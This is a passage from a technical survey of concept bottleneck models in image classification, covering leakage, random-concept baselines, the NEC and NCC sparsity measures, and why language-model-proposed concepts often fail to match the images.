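Substituting the definitions gives 3 × (stripes + grass) − (2 × stripes + grass), which equals 1 × stripes + 2 × grass. The new classifier agrees with the old one on every possible photograph. The surrogate "3 × stripes" failed when someone edited out the grass, but no edited photograph will reveal the wrong names in this one if we test only the final answer. The weights on "pizza" and "violin" also describe the arithmetic correctly, and only the names are wrong.

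Real backbones have hundreds or thousands of activations, and a bottleneck often has fewer concepts. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) explains why fewer can still be enough. When points in a high-dimensional space are measured along enough random directions, the distances between them stay nearly the same, apart from a common change of scale. Images that were far apart in the backbone remain far apart in the random scores, so a classifier can still separate them.

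The original lemma covers a finite set of points. Schmalwasser and colleagues point to a later version that covers a whole smooth surface, which matters because activations tend to lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The number of random directions needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, *m*, but only with the logarithm of the number of activations, *d*, and it is higher for strongly curved surfaces.

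For a flat surface, they construct the decision layer explicitly, under three assumptions:

- The activations *a* lie in an *m*-dimensional flat subspace. This means *a* = *Uz*, where *z* is a list of *m* numbers and the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1.
- The original decision layer is linear, with weights *W*, followed by softmax, a function that turns class scores into probabilities.
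- The *K* concept scores are *c* = *σ*(*Pa*), where *P* is a table of random numbers from a normal distribution, *K* is at least *m*, and *σ* is a function that one can undo.

The construction works backward from the scores. Undoing *σ* gives *σ*⁻¹(*c*) = *Pa* = *PUz*. The table *PU* has *K* rows and *m* columns, and because *P* is random, no column is a combination of the others (with probability 1). It therefore has a pseudoinverse, written (*PU*)⁺, which plays the part of an inverse for a table that isn't square. Applying it recovers *z*, and multiplying by *U* recovers the activations:

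*a* = *U*(*PU*)⁺*σ*⁻¹(*c*)

The new decision layer *h* then applies the old weights:

*h*(*c*) = softmax(*W U*(*PU*)⁺*σ*⁻¹(*c*))

This equals the original prediction for every image. If *σ* leaves its input unchanged, the product *W U*(*PU*)⁺ is a single table of weights, so an ordinary linear decision layer can compute this prediction. The pizza example is the smallest interesting case, with two activations and two random concepts. If the 2,048 activations of a ResNet-50 varied along only 100 independent directions, 100 random concepts would be enough.

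Real activations satisfy the first assumption only approximately. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a related result without it. They consider a linear classifier with weights *w* on *d* activations and ask how well another linear classifier can imitate it from *k* random concepts. The average squared error is at most

*λ* × (1 − *k*/*d*) × ‖*w*‖²

when *k* is smaller than *d*, and exactly 0 when *k* is at least *d*. Here *λ* is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. The limit falls in a straight line as concepts are added. For a ResNet-50, 1,024 random concepts bring it to half its starting value and 2,048 bring the error to zero. The label-free model for ImageNet described earlier had 4,523 concepts, more than twice as many as its backbone has activations. By this theorem, 4,523 random directions would let an unrestricted linear layer reproduce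 the original classifier perfectly.

Both proofs show that a suitable decision layer exists, but not that training will find it. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether it does on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They used CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone, replaced the concepts with a fixed random projection, and trained only the decision layer, with a penalty that favors few nonzero weights. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck.

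They then built standard bottlenecks, with concepts from a language model, a general knowledge database and a collection of labeled images. With the same number of concepts, these were only marginally more accurate than the random ones. A separate linear decoder, trained to rebuild the activations from the random scores, also became more accurate as the number of directions grew, which the reconstruction argument predicts. The pattern was the same on bird images, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset.

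### Leakage

Leakage is information about the class that concept scores carry beyond what the concepts themselves would reveal. The pizza score is an extreme case, since pizza doesn't help to identify a zebra. Scores with sensible names can also leak. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

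*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let *C* be the true value of a concept, *Ĉ* the score that the bottleneck computes for it, and *Y* the class. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept score has task leakage if

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

Suppose half the photographs show zebras, half show horses, and hooves are visible in all of them. The true value of "hooves" is always 1, so it contains no information about which animal is shown. But if the score for hooves is 0.9 on every zebra and 0.8 on every horse, the score identifies the animal, which is one bit of information. The same paper also defines inter-concept leakage, in which the score for one concept contains more information about a second concept than the first concept's true value does. For example,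 the hooves score might rise when the animal has stripes.

In the hooves example, rounding each score to yes or no removes the leak. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts carried no information about the class. A bottleneck with continuous scores still classified accurately, but with yes-or-no scores, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which is chance level. Rounding may not be enough when there are many concepts, because even ten yes-or-no scores allow 1,024 combinations, more than the number of classes in ImageNet.

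A more recent test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so a photo of a truck may get the labels of a frog photo, and then retrains the model. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that if a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean, the retrained model should do no better than chance (10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on CIFAR-100). In the paper's tests, the label-free pipeline leaked strongly because its decision layer could recover the class from the continuous scores. This result fits the reconstruction argument, since a projection trained on shuffled labels is close to arbitrary.

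Schmalwasser and colleagues found that leakage and inaccurate concept scores can each occur without the other. Leakage tends to go unnoticed because it doesn't reduce accuracy and may raise it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* therefore proposes a score that compares how well the class can be predicted from the learned concepts and from the true ones, starting with the concepts least related to the class. Computing this score requires true labels for every concept, which the label-free pipeline doesn't have.

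### Limiting the number of concepts

Without true labels, researchers can at least make reconstruction harder by restricting each decision to a few concepts. The pizza classifier needs both of its scores, because neither "pizza" nor "violin" alone is proportional to the zebra score. Rebuilding the activations from random mixtures usually takes many mixtures at once, but a concept that really distinguishes a class can largely identify it alone. The restriction should therefore lower accuracy more for random concepts than for real ones, as Yan and colleagues found when they cut the number of phrases from 512 to 64.

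Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing bottlenecks at the same Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), which is the number of nonzero weights in the decision layer divided by the number of classes. The label-free ImageNet model has 34,550 nonzero weights and 1,000 classes, so its NEC is about 35. To compare two methods at an NEC of 5, researchers increase the penalty on these weights until each model averages five nonzero weights per class.

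When there are few classes, limiting NEC also limits how many concepts the whole model can use. With three classes and an NEC of 5, it can use at most 15. Some classes need more variety than that, even if each image needs only a few concepts. For example, a pineapple in a field and a peeled pineapple belong to the same ImageNet class but look quite different. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a measure that counts concepts per decision, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC).

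For one image and one class, a concept's contribution is its score times its weight, ignoring the sign. NCC is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to a chosen share *τ* of the total, usually 95 percent, averaged over all images and all classes.

The zebra photograph from the first section can serve as an example. The contributions to the two classes were:

| Concept | Zebra | Horse |
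|---|---|---|
| black and white stripes | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| a savanna | 0.3 | 0 |
| a saddle | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| hooves | 0 | 0 |
| total | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 95 percent of the total | 2.09 | 1.805 |

For zebra, stripes alone give 1.8, which is too little, but adding savanna brings the total to 2.1, which is enough, so the count is 2. Horse needs both stripes and saddle, so its count is also 2, and the NCC for this photograph is 2. The same model's NEC is 2.5, because zebra has three nonzero weights and horse has two. If *τ* is raised to 100 percent, NCC equals NEC, provided no score is exactly zero. On a dataset with seven kinds of skin lesion, De Santis and colleagues' own model kept 47 concepts at an NCC of 5, compared with 29 at an NEC of 5.

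Both measures show how much of a bottleneck's accuracy depends on using many concepts at once. De Santis and colleagues retrained the label-free pipeline's decision layer at several levels of sparsity. On birds, accuracy averaged 71.1 percent over NCC values from 5 to 30, but was only 58.1 percent at an NCC of 5. On ImageNet, it averaged 69.1 percent and was 62.2 percent at an NCC of 5. Some of this loss would occur even without leakage, because a few concepts may not be enough to identify a class even when they are measured perfectly. Separating the effect of leakage from the effect of having too few concepts requires running the random-word test under the same NCC limit.

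### Random words on bird photographs

De Santis and colleagues did this with VLG-CBM, a method from Srivastava and colleagues that uses a language model to list concepts for each class and an object detector, Grounding DINO, to find them in the training images. Srivastava and colleagues presented VLG-CBM as a way to control leakage, and at an NEC of 5 it was more accurate than all the earlier methods they tested.

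De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept with "bird" followed by a random word of three to eight letters, as in "bird pizza". The prefix made it more likely that the detector would sometimes report a match. With these random names, VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of the original classifier (76.7 percent) at an NCC of about 1.5, which means it used one or two concepts per prediction.

The cause was a shortcut in the labeling. To save computation, VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in images of the class that the language model listed it under. If "bird pizza" is listed for the great grey shrike, the detector searches for it only in photographs of shrikes. It may report a match in some of them, while images of all other birds are labeled "absent". A concept layer trained on these labels learns to detect shrikes, so the "bird pizza" score works as a score for the class itself. Making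 the decision layer sparse doesn't prevent this kind of leakage, because the layer needs only one such score per class and doesn't have to reconstruct the class from many scores.

The same shortcut can occur with sensible names. If a score for "black mask across the eyes" is trained on labels restricted to shrikes, it may also detect shrikes rather than the mask, and its explanations would look excellent. Partially Shared CBMs, described in the first section, restrict their labels in a similar way and could have this problem wherever a concept appears on only one list.

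When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially for real and random concepts alike. The expected trade-off also returned, with accuracy rising as they allowed more concepts per decision (a higher NCC). At low NCC, real concepts now did slightly better than random words. The difference was larger for their own method, which takes its concepts from the backbone. At an NCC of 3 to 5, its real concepts beat both the random words and VLG-CBM's concepts, but from about 10 upward, random words did as well.

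Comparing real concept names with random ones is the best reply to the argument that accuracy provides no evidence about concepts. If real names give higher accuracy with the same labeling procedure and the same small number of concepts, the difference must come from the content of the names. A paper that reports only the accuracy of its real concepts omits this difference, which is the relevant quantity.

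But accuracy with random words stayed far above chance even under tight limits, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that controlling NCC "is still not enough to eliminate leakage". Leakage also persists in the tree used in *Concept Flow Models*, where each branching point can use only its own concepts. With random concepts on CIFAR-10, the tree reached 75 percent accuracy, which is lower than a flat bottleneck with the same number of concepts but far above the 10 percent expected by chance.

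Higher accuracy than random words is also a result for the whole list, so it doesn't validate any single concept. "Gray body" could outperform "bird pizza" because gray bodies identify shrikes, or because the system that labels the images gives "gray body" a high score when an image shows the bare branches where shrikes often perch. De Santis and colleagues note that there is still no systematic way to tell whether a bottleneck has learned a concept as intended or through a correlation of this kind, because the step from image to concept score remains a black box.

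## Why do language models propose visual structure that the images do not show?

De Santis and colleagues chose names such as "bird pizza" because they are meaningless. The phrases that language models write are usually meaningful, but many describe nothing that a classifier could find in its images. Published concept lists contain at least four kinds of mismatch between phrases and images.

| Problem with the concept | Example | Task |
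|---|---|---|
| nobody could see it in any picture | "most common type of precancerous lesion in the united states" | telling seven kinds of skin lesion apart |
| it is visible, but probably not in these pictures | "nose, ears, lips, and hands" | the same |
| the pictures show it for every class | "a tail" | telling airplanes, birds, dogs and horses apart |
| it is too fine for the image encoder | "legs" | CIFAR-10, whose photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels |

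Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, found both skin-lesion phrases among concepts written by GPT-3. They used the method of Yang and colleagues, in which GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class and a program cuts them into shorter phrases. Many of the resulting phrases give general medical information, such as "considered to be low-risk" and "may not become apparent for years". "At least one in their lifetime" is probably the end of a longer sentence. De Santis and colleagues had the same problem with skin lesions, with proposed concepts that included "warm to the touch" and "medical report".

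"Nose, ears, lips, and hands" presumably describes where on the body a lesion tends to appear. A doctor could use that information. But the pictures in this dataset were taken with a dermatoscope, which magnifies a small patch of skin, so they are unlikely to include a nose.

In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, the concept lists for bird, airplane, dog and horse all include "a tail". Each list is correct, but a yes-or-no concept can't help separate classes that all have the same answer. Separating four classes takes at least two such concepts, because one can only divide them into two groups. "Two wings" and "small size" would be enough, since a bird has both, an airplane has only the wings, a dog has only the small size, and a horse has neither.

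Encoders lose fine detail in larger pictures too. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) redrew pictures of animals from the activations of three multimodal models (language models that also accept images). The redrawn animals kept their species, pose and main colors, but their fine texture was blurry. A dermatologist may therefore be able to see a "slightly rough surface", another concept on the skin-lesion list, when the encoder has lost it.

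Small objects cause similar trouble. Han, Tong and colleagues asked multimodal models which of four things an image contained in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025). GPT-5 was right 90.7 percent of the time when the object filled 30 to 60 percent of the image and 73.6 percent when it filled less than 30 percent. Claude Opus 4 did about equally badly on the smallest and largest objects, so size wasn't the only factor.

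### A name without pictures

The simplest cause is a prompt that contains only class names, because the language model then can't fit its list to the pictures in the dataset. This explains the nose and ears, and errors such as GPT-3 describing the Tornado fighter jet as a funnel-shaped cloud.

The wording of a prompt can make a language model more likely to propose structure that the images do not show. For example, the label-free pipeline also asks for the broader categories an object belongs to, and a category such as "vehicle" is hard to point to in a picture.

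In a small test that resembles the proposer's situation, Han and colleagues asked several multimodal models what was visible in an image and gave them four options, but attached no image. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "A purple and white striped wall", and GPT-5 answered "a person's arm". One model replied "Red and white striped wall", which was not among the options. Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b pointed out that they had no image. The test used only two questions and an arbitrary selection of models, so it can't show how common such answers are, but it shows that models can produce fluent visual detail without a picture. A request for the typical features of a named class gives a model even less reason to object.

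### What people leave out of text

Another possible cause is reporting bias, people's tendency to write down what is worth saying and leave out what is obvious. For example, most people think of bananas as yellow, but "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021, *The World of an Octopus*).

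Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often 521 everyday objects appear in each of eleven colors, then compared the answers with text. In a collection of books, writers put a color word directly before the names of objects with one typical color, such as carrots, about 5.6 percent of the time, and before the names of objects that come in any color, such as shirts, 20.3 percent of the time. The language models in the study predicted colors about as well as simple word counts did, and their predictions matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgments.

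Those models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion parameters in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* The table shows how often each method named the right color for objects that have only one.

| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
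| most frequent color word in the book collection | 43.9 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.4 |
| RoBERTa (335 million) | 42.9 |
| smallest GPT-3, with five worked examples | 19.7 |
| largest GPT-3, with five worked examples | 82.3 |
| largest PaLM, with five worked examples | 80.8 |

Liu and colleagues also examined ten errors made by the largest PaLM model and judged only one, a red picnic basket, to be a clear mistake. The others came from ambiguous questions or from the way the dataset was built. The researchers couldn't tell whether large models infer typical colors from many indirect clues or have memorized longer passages that state them. Either way, color is no longer good evidence that reporting bias spoils concept lists.

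The bias is still strong for other kinds of visual information. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines the captions that vision-language models learn from. A person who photographs a cat to the left of a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog", because "left of" makes the position sound important. For similar reasons, people rarely say how many objects are in a picture or mention what is missing from it.

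Kamath and colleagues searched the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion images with text from the web, for words that suggest spatial relations, negation or counting. They checked 100 matches of each kind by hand to exclude phrases such as "right of way". They estimate that only 0.1 percent of the captions describe a spatial relation that the image shows, 0.1 percent use negation and 1.7 percent involve counting. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent. On test questions about position, number, absence and time, openly available models scored 54 points below people on average. Larger models and more data of the same kind did not close the gap.

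This affects both which concepts enter a concept graph and how they are scored, because models like CLIP, which often do the scoring, also learn from such captions. A zebra classifier might rule out horses by their lack of stripes, but people seldom write "no stripes", and CLIP-like models are bad at scoring it.

The idea that reporting bias shapes concept lists is still conjecture. Kamath and colleagues measured captions and models trained on them, whereas a proposer answers a direct request for distinguishing features and so may mention things that a caption would omit. The bias also explains missing concepts better than strange ones. It could explain why a list for "zebra" leaves out the grass underfoot, but not why a list for a skin lesion includes its treatment.

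### What text teaches about seeing

Language models may also learn some aspects of a concept better than others from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models' ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 scales with people's ratings. Some scales covered emotions and general properties, such as how exciting a flower is. Others covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or movement, such as how much they experience it with their hands.

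They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. It did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, but in only 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, accounted for all six successes on the sensory and movement scales.

GPT-4 also improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on the scales that people's ratings link to vision. That link explained about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26 percent for Google's Gemini over the text-only PaLM. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of images, because each pair of models differs in other ways that the companies have not described. Rating how strongly people experience a word through sight is also a different task from listing what a photograph shows.

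Other evidence is more favorable to text-trained models. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the text-trained model LLaMA3-70B named objects from descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite". It was right 79.5 percent of the time after one worked example and 89.5 percent after 24. The same study used the model's internal representations to predict which of three pictured objects people would choose as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 43.5 percent for an older kind of word vector and 33.3 percent for guessing.

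The model had therefore learned a good deal from text alone about which objects people find alike. However, its task was to name an object from a description, and one good clue can be enough for that. A proposer instead starts with the name and has to choose, from everything true of the object, what a particular set of images will show.

Han and colleagues present the broadest evidence that language models learn something about vision from text. They trained more than a hundred language models on controlled mixtures of text, attached an image encoder to each, trained the combined models on images, and tested them with questions about pictures. Scores rose as the share of code, mathematics and science in the original text increased, until that share reached about 75 percent. Text describing how things look also helped, but a small amount gave most of the benefit. The best mixture contained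 about 60 percent reasoning text and 15 percent visual description.

Training on text mainly improved the models' ability to reason about a picture. Han and colleagues found this benefit with all three image encoders they tried. Perception depended more on the encoder and on later training with images. When the researchers removed perception examples from that later training, scores fell most on general questions about images and on reading text and charts.

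These results rule out any simple claim that a language model can't know what things look like. But they don't show that a model given only a class name can propose structure that the images show, because in every test by Han and colleagues that showed this benefit, the model received an image through an encoder. A model can learn from text that zebras have stripes and that stripes may be hard to see from a distance, but not whether the zebras in a given dataset stand far away.

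### The world's regularities and a classifier's shortcuts

Even a language model that described every object perfectly could write a graph that is wrong about a classifier. Suppose one zebra classifier computes 1 × stripes + 2 × grass and another computes 3 × stripes. A language model that receives only the word "zebra" proposes the same graph for both. If the graph includes grass, it is wrong about the second classifier, and if it omits grass, it is wrong about the first.

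Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found that real classifiers learn such shortcuts, including the use of background to identify birds. A language model might guess that shortcut, because water birds live near water and the label-free pipeline asks what people commonly see around an object. The same researchers also tested stacked images in which a digit above a coat always matched the right answer, and the network relied on the digit. A language model would have no reason to propose a digit based on what it knows about coats.

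A shortcut that reflects a real-world pattern may therefore get onto the language model's list by luck, but one that arises by accident in a single dataset almost certainly won't. Even when a shortcut is on the list, the list doesn't show whether the classifier uses that shortcut or how much weight it has.

### When the proposer sees the images

Many recent systems put example photographs in the prompt, which give the model visual information that a class name lacks. A multimodal model can then detect that none of the dermatoscope pictures shows a nose, and that every picture in the coat dataset has a digit in it.

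Asking the right questions about pictures can also make up for reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues compared captions that people wrote for the same photographs under different instructions. When the instructions asked for more detail, people mentioned number and position two to three times as often. Targeted instructions also led them to mention absences and changes over time. A proposer's prompt could likewise ask how many parts are visible, where they are, and what is missing.

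All of this assumes that the model reports what is in the picture. It may instead answer from a language prior, which is what its training on text leads it to expect. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues tested this in *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), using black-and-white line drawings of objects with a typical color, such as strawberries. They colored in anywhere from none to all of each object and asked what color it was in the image.

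When a drawing had no color, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named one in 15 to 25 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and the 173 human participants never did. None of the models made this error on abstract shapes, so it came from associations the models had learned between objects and colors. When a fifth of the object was filled in with its usual color, all five models called most objects colored, while people still answered "white" about 70 percent of the time.

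Nemitz and colleagues also asked each model to state how much of an object must be colored before it would use the color's name. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60 percent of cases on objects with a strong typical color. In one example, it set the threshold at half, described an apple as mostly white, and still called it red. The models could estimate the colored area accurately, so misjudging that area doesn't explain the answers.

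Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, measured the effect on a wider range of scenes. In one picture a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum, and most of the leading models they asked reported that he had written 114, the correct total. Their benchmark contains 4,500 questions about unusual but possible scenes. Each model first answers without the image, which reveals its own expectation, and then with it. The score counts only the questions on which the first answer was wrong:

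prior adherence = questions where the answer stays the same with the image / questions where the answer without the image was wrong

Across 24 models, prior adherence ranged from 26 percent for GPT-5.5 to 72 percent for a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. The overall results in *Seeing is Believing* suggest that larger models do better, although the paper concludes that they do not. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, prior adherence fell from 51.5 percent in the 2-billion-parameter version to 30.0 percent in the 38-billion-parameter one. The paper's conclusion holds only for some categories of question.

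Ma, Zhuang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's prior adherence rose from 42.7 to 47.7 percent when they had it reason step by step. Instructing it to focus on the image lowered the rate only to 40.6 percent.

A model can even encode the right visual evidence without using it in its answers. Li and colleagues showed three small multimodal models pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, and the models gave almost no correct counts. They then redrew each picture from the model's final-layer activations, using a decoder trained only on ordinary photographs so that it wouldn't have learned to add extra legs. People who looked at the redrawn animals counted the altered number of legs in 93 to 98 percent of cases, which shows that the leg count could be decoded from the activations.

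Li and colleagues then gave six models the same facts as either an image or a sentence and told the models to rely on them. The models did so 73.9 percent of the time with a sentence and 45.7 percent with an image. This comparison favors the sentence because it states the answer outright. But when the models were told to ignore the evidence, the two formats gave almost the same result, 69.5 and 68.9 percent, so the difficulty was specific to following the image.

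Li and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that shifts a model between relying on the picture and relying on its expectations. A model passed their main test on a question only if it followed the picture when told to and ignored it when told to. The six models passed on 14.7 percent of questions with written instructions, and on 37.7 percent when the researchers set the activations along that direction instead. A random direction gave 5.9 percent. So the evidence about the picture could affect the answer, but the models often failed to use it.

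These rates don't measure how often a proposer lists something that isn't there, because the experiments use pictures chosen to contradict expectations. Most photographs of zebras do show the expected stripes. The conflict between expectation and image matters most in datasets with unusual pictures or correlations, where a graph based on general knowledge is also least likely to fit.

Showing a language model the data can solve the problem of missing images and remove much of the effect of reporting bias, provided that the model uses what it is shown. But the data can't reveal a classifier's shortcuts. Two zebra classifiers can learn from the same photographs and give grass different weights, so adding those photographs to the prompt doesn't identify which classifier the language model is describing. A language model that detects the digit above every coat can add "digit" to its list, but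 whether the classifier's decision layer uses the digit, the coat or both depends on weights that the language model hasn't been given.

### Filters for visual relevance

The other common remedy is to let the language model propose freely and then delete the bad concepts. Kim and colleagues built an early filter of this kind for the skin-lesion list. They reasoned that CLIP's score for a visual phrase should vary from picture to picture, while its score for a non-visual phrase should stay about the same. Their visual activation score for a concept *c* is

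*V*(*c*) = standard deviation of CLIP's score for *c* over a set of images

Suppose four images score 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20 for "dark brown mole", which gives a standard deviation of 0.05. If the same images score 0.22, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.21 for "considered to be low-risk", the standard deviation is 0.005, so the filter favors "dark brown mole".

On the real list, the lowest-scoring phrases were about treatment, causes and risk. Four of the five highest-scoring phrases described how a mole, a bump or a patch of skin looks. Yang and colleagues' method misclassified one picture, and its leading concept for the correct class was "early detection and treatment of skin lesions can help prevent skin cancer". After filtering, the leading concept was "surrounded by red, inflamed skin" and the prediction was correct.

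The filter raised accuracy most when there were few labeled pictures for training. Kim and colleagues also computed the score on everyday photographs from ImageNet and COCO. The table shows percent accuracy on the skin lesions.

| Images used to compute *V* | 1 labeled picture per class | 16 per class | All training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (no filter) | 36.5 | 58.5 | 80.8 |
| skin lesions | 53.2 | 61.4 | 81.0 |
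| ImageNet | 48.5 | 62.1 | 80.9 |
| COCO | 47.7 | 62.3 | 80.8 |

With all the training pictures, the filter barely changed accuracy, so a bottleneck full of phrases about treatment and risk was about as accurate as one with visual concepts. This fits the experiments with random words, in which a decision layer with enough data could use the scores even though their names were meaningless.

Kim and colleagues present the results with ImageNet and COCO as an advantage, since medical pictures are expensive to collect. But the results also reveal a weakness in *V*, because a score that works about as well on pictures of dogs and kitchens measures whether a phrase is visual in general, not whether the medical images show it. Even when they computed *V* on the skin-lesion pictures, "nose, ears, lips, and hands" was among the five highest-scoring concepts.

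Zhao and colleagues use a filter more closely tied to the task. It keeps a concept only if its four highest CLIP scores among images of the class average above 0.20. This can remove concepts that don't appear in the dataset, but only if CLIP gives them low scores. Four images that CLIP misjudges are enough to keep such a concept.

Concepts that every class shares need a different test. Yang and colleagues' method, which Kim and colleagues kept alongside their own score, averages CLIP's scores for a concept within each class and divides by the total, so that the shares *s* add up to 1. It then computes

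*D*(*c*) = Σ *s* × log *s*, summed over the classes

*D* is lowest when all the shares are equal. If "a tail" scores the same for airplanes, birds, dogs and horses, each share is 1/4 and *D* is −1.386. If "hooves" averages 0.30 for horses and 0.20 for the others, *D* is −1.369. The difference is small because CLIP's scores are close together, but it is enough to rank hooves above tails.

The label-free pipeline partly checks for details that are too fine. It drops a concept if the backbone's activations can't reproduce CLIP's scores for it. This check fails if CLIP's encoder has lost the detail, or if the backbone can reproduce the scores using something else in the picture.

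None of these filters tests the decision layer of the classifier that the graph is supposed to explain. In the invented classifier with activations for stripes, grass and mane, "an upright mane" has zero weight but could pass every filter, because it is visible, present in the photographs, more typical of zebras than of horses, and decodable from the backbone. The filters also can't add grass if the language model never proposed it.

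## When a concept is visible, does its score measure what its name says?

At best, filters leave only concepts that the images show. A score named "stripes" may still track something else, such as the grass around most zebras. To check this, researchers need to know what each image contains, which the label-free pipeline does not provide. They can use computer-drawn images whose contents are known, or have people label photographs.

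### A test with drawn shapes

Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of computer-drawn objects that each have a shape, a color and a texture, such as a red striped square. They trained a small backbone on pictures with several objects, froze it, and built bottlenecks to classify pictures of a single object. With 36 classes, guessing is right about 3 percent of the time.

They then compared two decision layers on the same concept scores. One learned from the scores in the usual way, and the other applied the correct rule, under which "red", "striped" and "square" together mean a red striped square. A learned layer can use scores that measure something other than the concepts they are named after, as in the pizza and violin example, but the correct rule works only if the scores measure those concepts.

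The table shows percent accuracy. In the first four rows the concept labels are all correct, but the pictures used to learn the concepts differ. The last four rows use pictures from the task itself and vary the labels.

| How the bottleneck learned its concepts | Concept scores | Learned decision layer | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| pictures from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| pictures of several objects that all show the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
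| pictures of several objects, at least one of which shows it | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| correct labels with 25 percent random noise | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned layer was almost perfectly accurate in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show that some of the bottlenecks had learned the wrong concepts. With labels from the object detector Grounding DINO, the correct rule did barely better than guessing.

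The accuracy of the concept scores can also mislead. Suppose the 36 classes come from three shapes, three textures and four colors. Each picture then shows three of the ten concepts, so a system that marks every concept absent is right 70 percent of the time, but even the correct rule can't identify the class from those scores. Something similar probably happened with the 85 percent in Grounding DINO's row, because it labeled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but had trouble detecting other concepts. In the second row, only 70 percent of concept scores are right but 99 percent of classes are, probably because the scores were consistently too high or too low but still ranked the right color above the others.

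### Concepts learned from other pictures

The bottleneck that learned from abstract patterns had correct labels, but its scores transferred badly because stripes that fill a whole picture produce different activations from stripes on one small shape. Many real systems run the same risk when they learn concepts from a general set of labeled images, such as Broden, and apply them to a different task.

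Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that requires no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell from the activations which of the two collections an image belongs to. If *ε* is its error rate, the estimated distance between the collections is

*d* ≈ 2 × (1 − 2*ε*)

The value of *d* ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess (*ε* = 0.5), to 2, when it is always right. By a theorem from earlier work, the average error of a concept score on the task is at most its error on the training collection plus *d*/2, plus two terms treated as constant or negligible. At *d* = 2 this adds 1, the largest error a yes-or-no concept can have, so the limit guarantees nothing. *d* worked better as a warning sign. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 across the image sources for Elements and above 0.85 in a comparison of bird photographs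 with Broden.

### Why some wrong labels do little harm

The bottleneck trained on noisy labels agreed with 75 percent of those labels but 98 percent of the true ones. The one trained on CLIP's labels agreed with 79 percent of those labels but 56 percent of the true ones. A bottleneck learns labeling errors when they follow a pattern that the backbone's activations can reproduce.

Let *c* be the true label for a concept, *c̃* the label used in training, *ĉ* the fitted score and *aⱼ* one of the activations. Fitting a weighted sum of activations stops when no change to any weight would reduce the error, which means that for every *j*

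E[(*ĉ* − *c̃*) *aⱼ*] = 0

For the same weights to be the best possible ones for the true labels, they must satisfy

E[(*ĉ* − *c*) *aⱼ*] = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves a condition on the labels alone:

E[(*c̃* − *c*) *aⱼ*] = 0 for every *j*

The labeling errors must be uncorrelated with every activation. Perfect labels satisfy this, but so do wrong labels whose errors cancel.

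The difference appears even with just two photographs of water, one of which also contains a boat. The backbone has a single activation, which is 1 when there is water, and the boat score is a weight *w* times this activation. The last column gives the *w* that minimizes the squared error.

| Labels for "boat" | Harbor with a boat | Empty lake | Best *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
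| wrong on both photographs | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "boat" whenever there is water | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row both labels are wrong, but the errors are −1 and +1. Each is multiplied by an activation of 1, so they add up to 0 and the weight doesn't change. In the third row only one label is wrong, so nothing offsets its error of +1 and the boat score becomes a water score.

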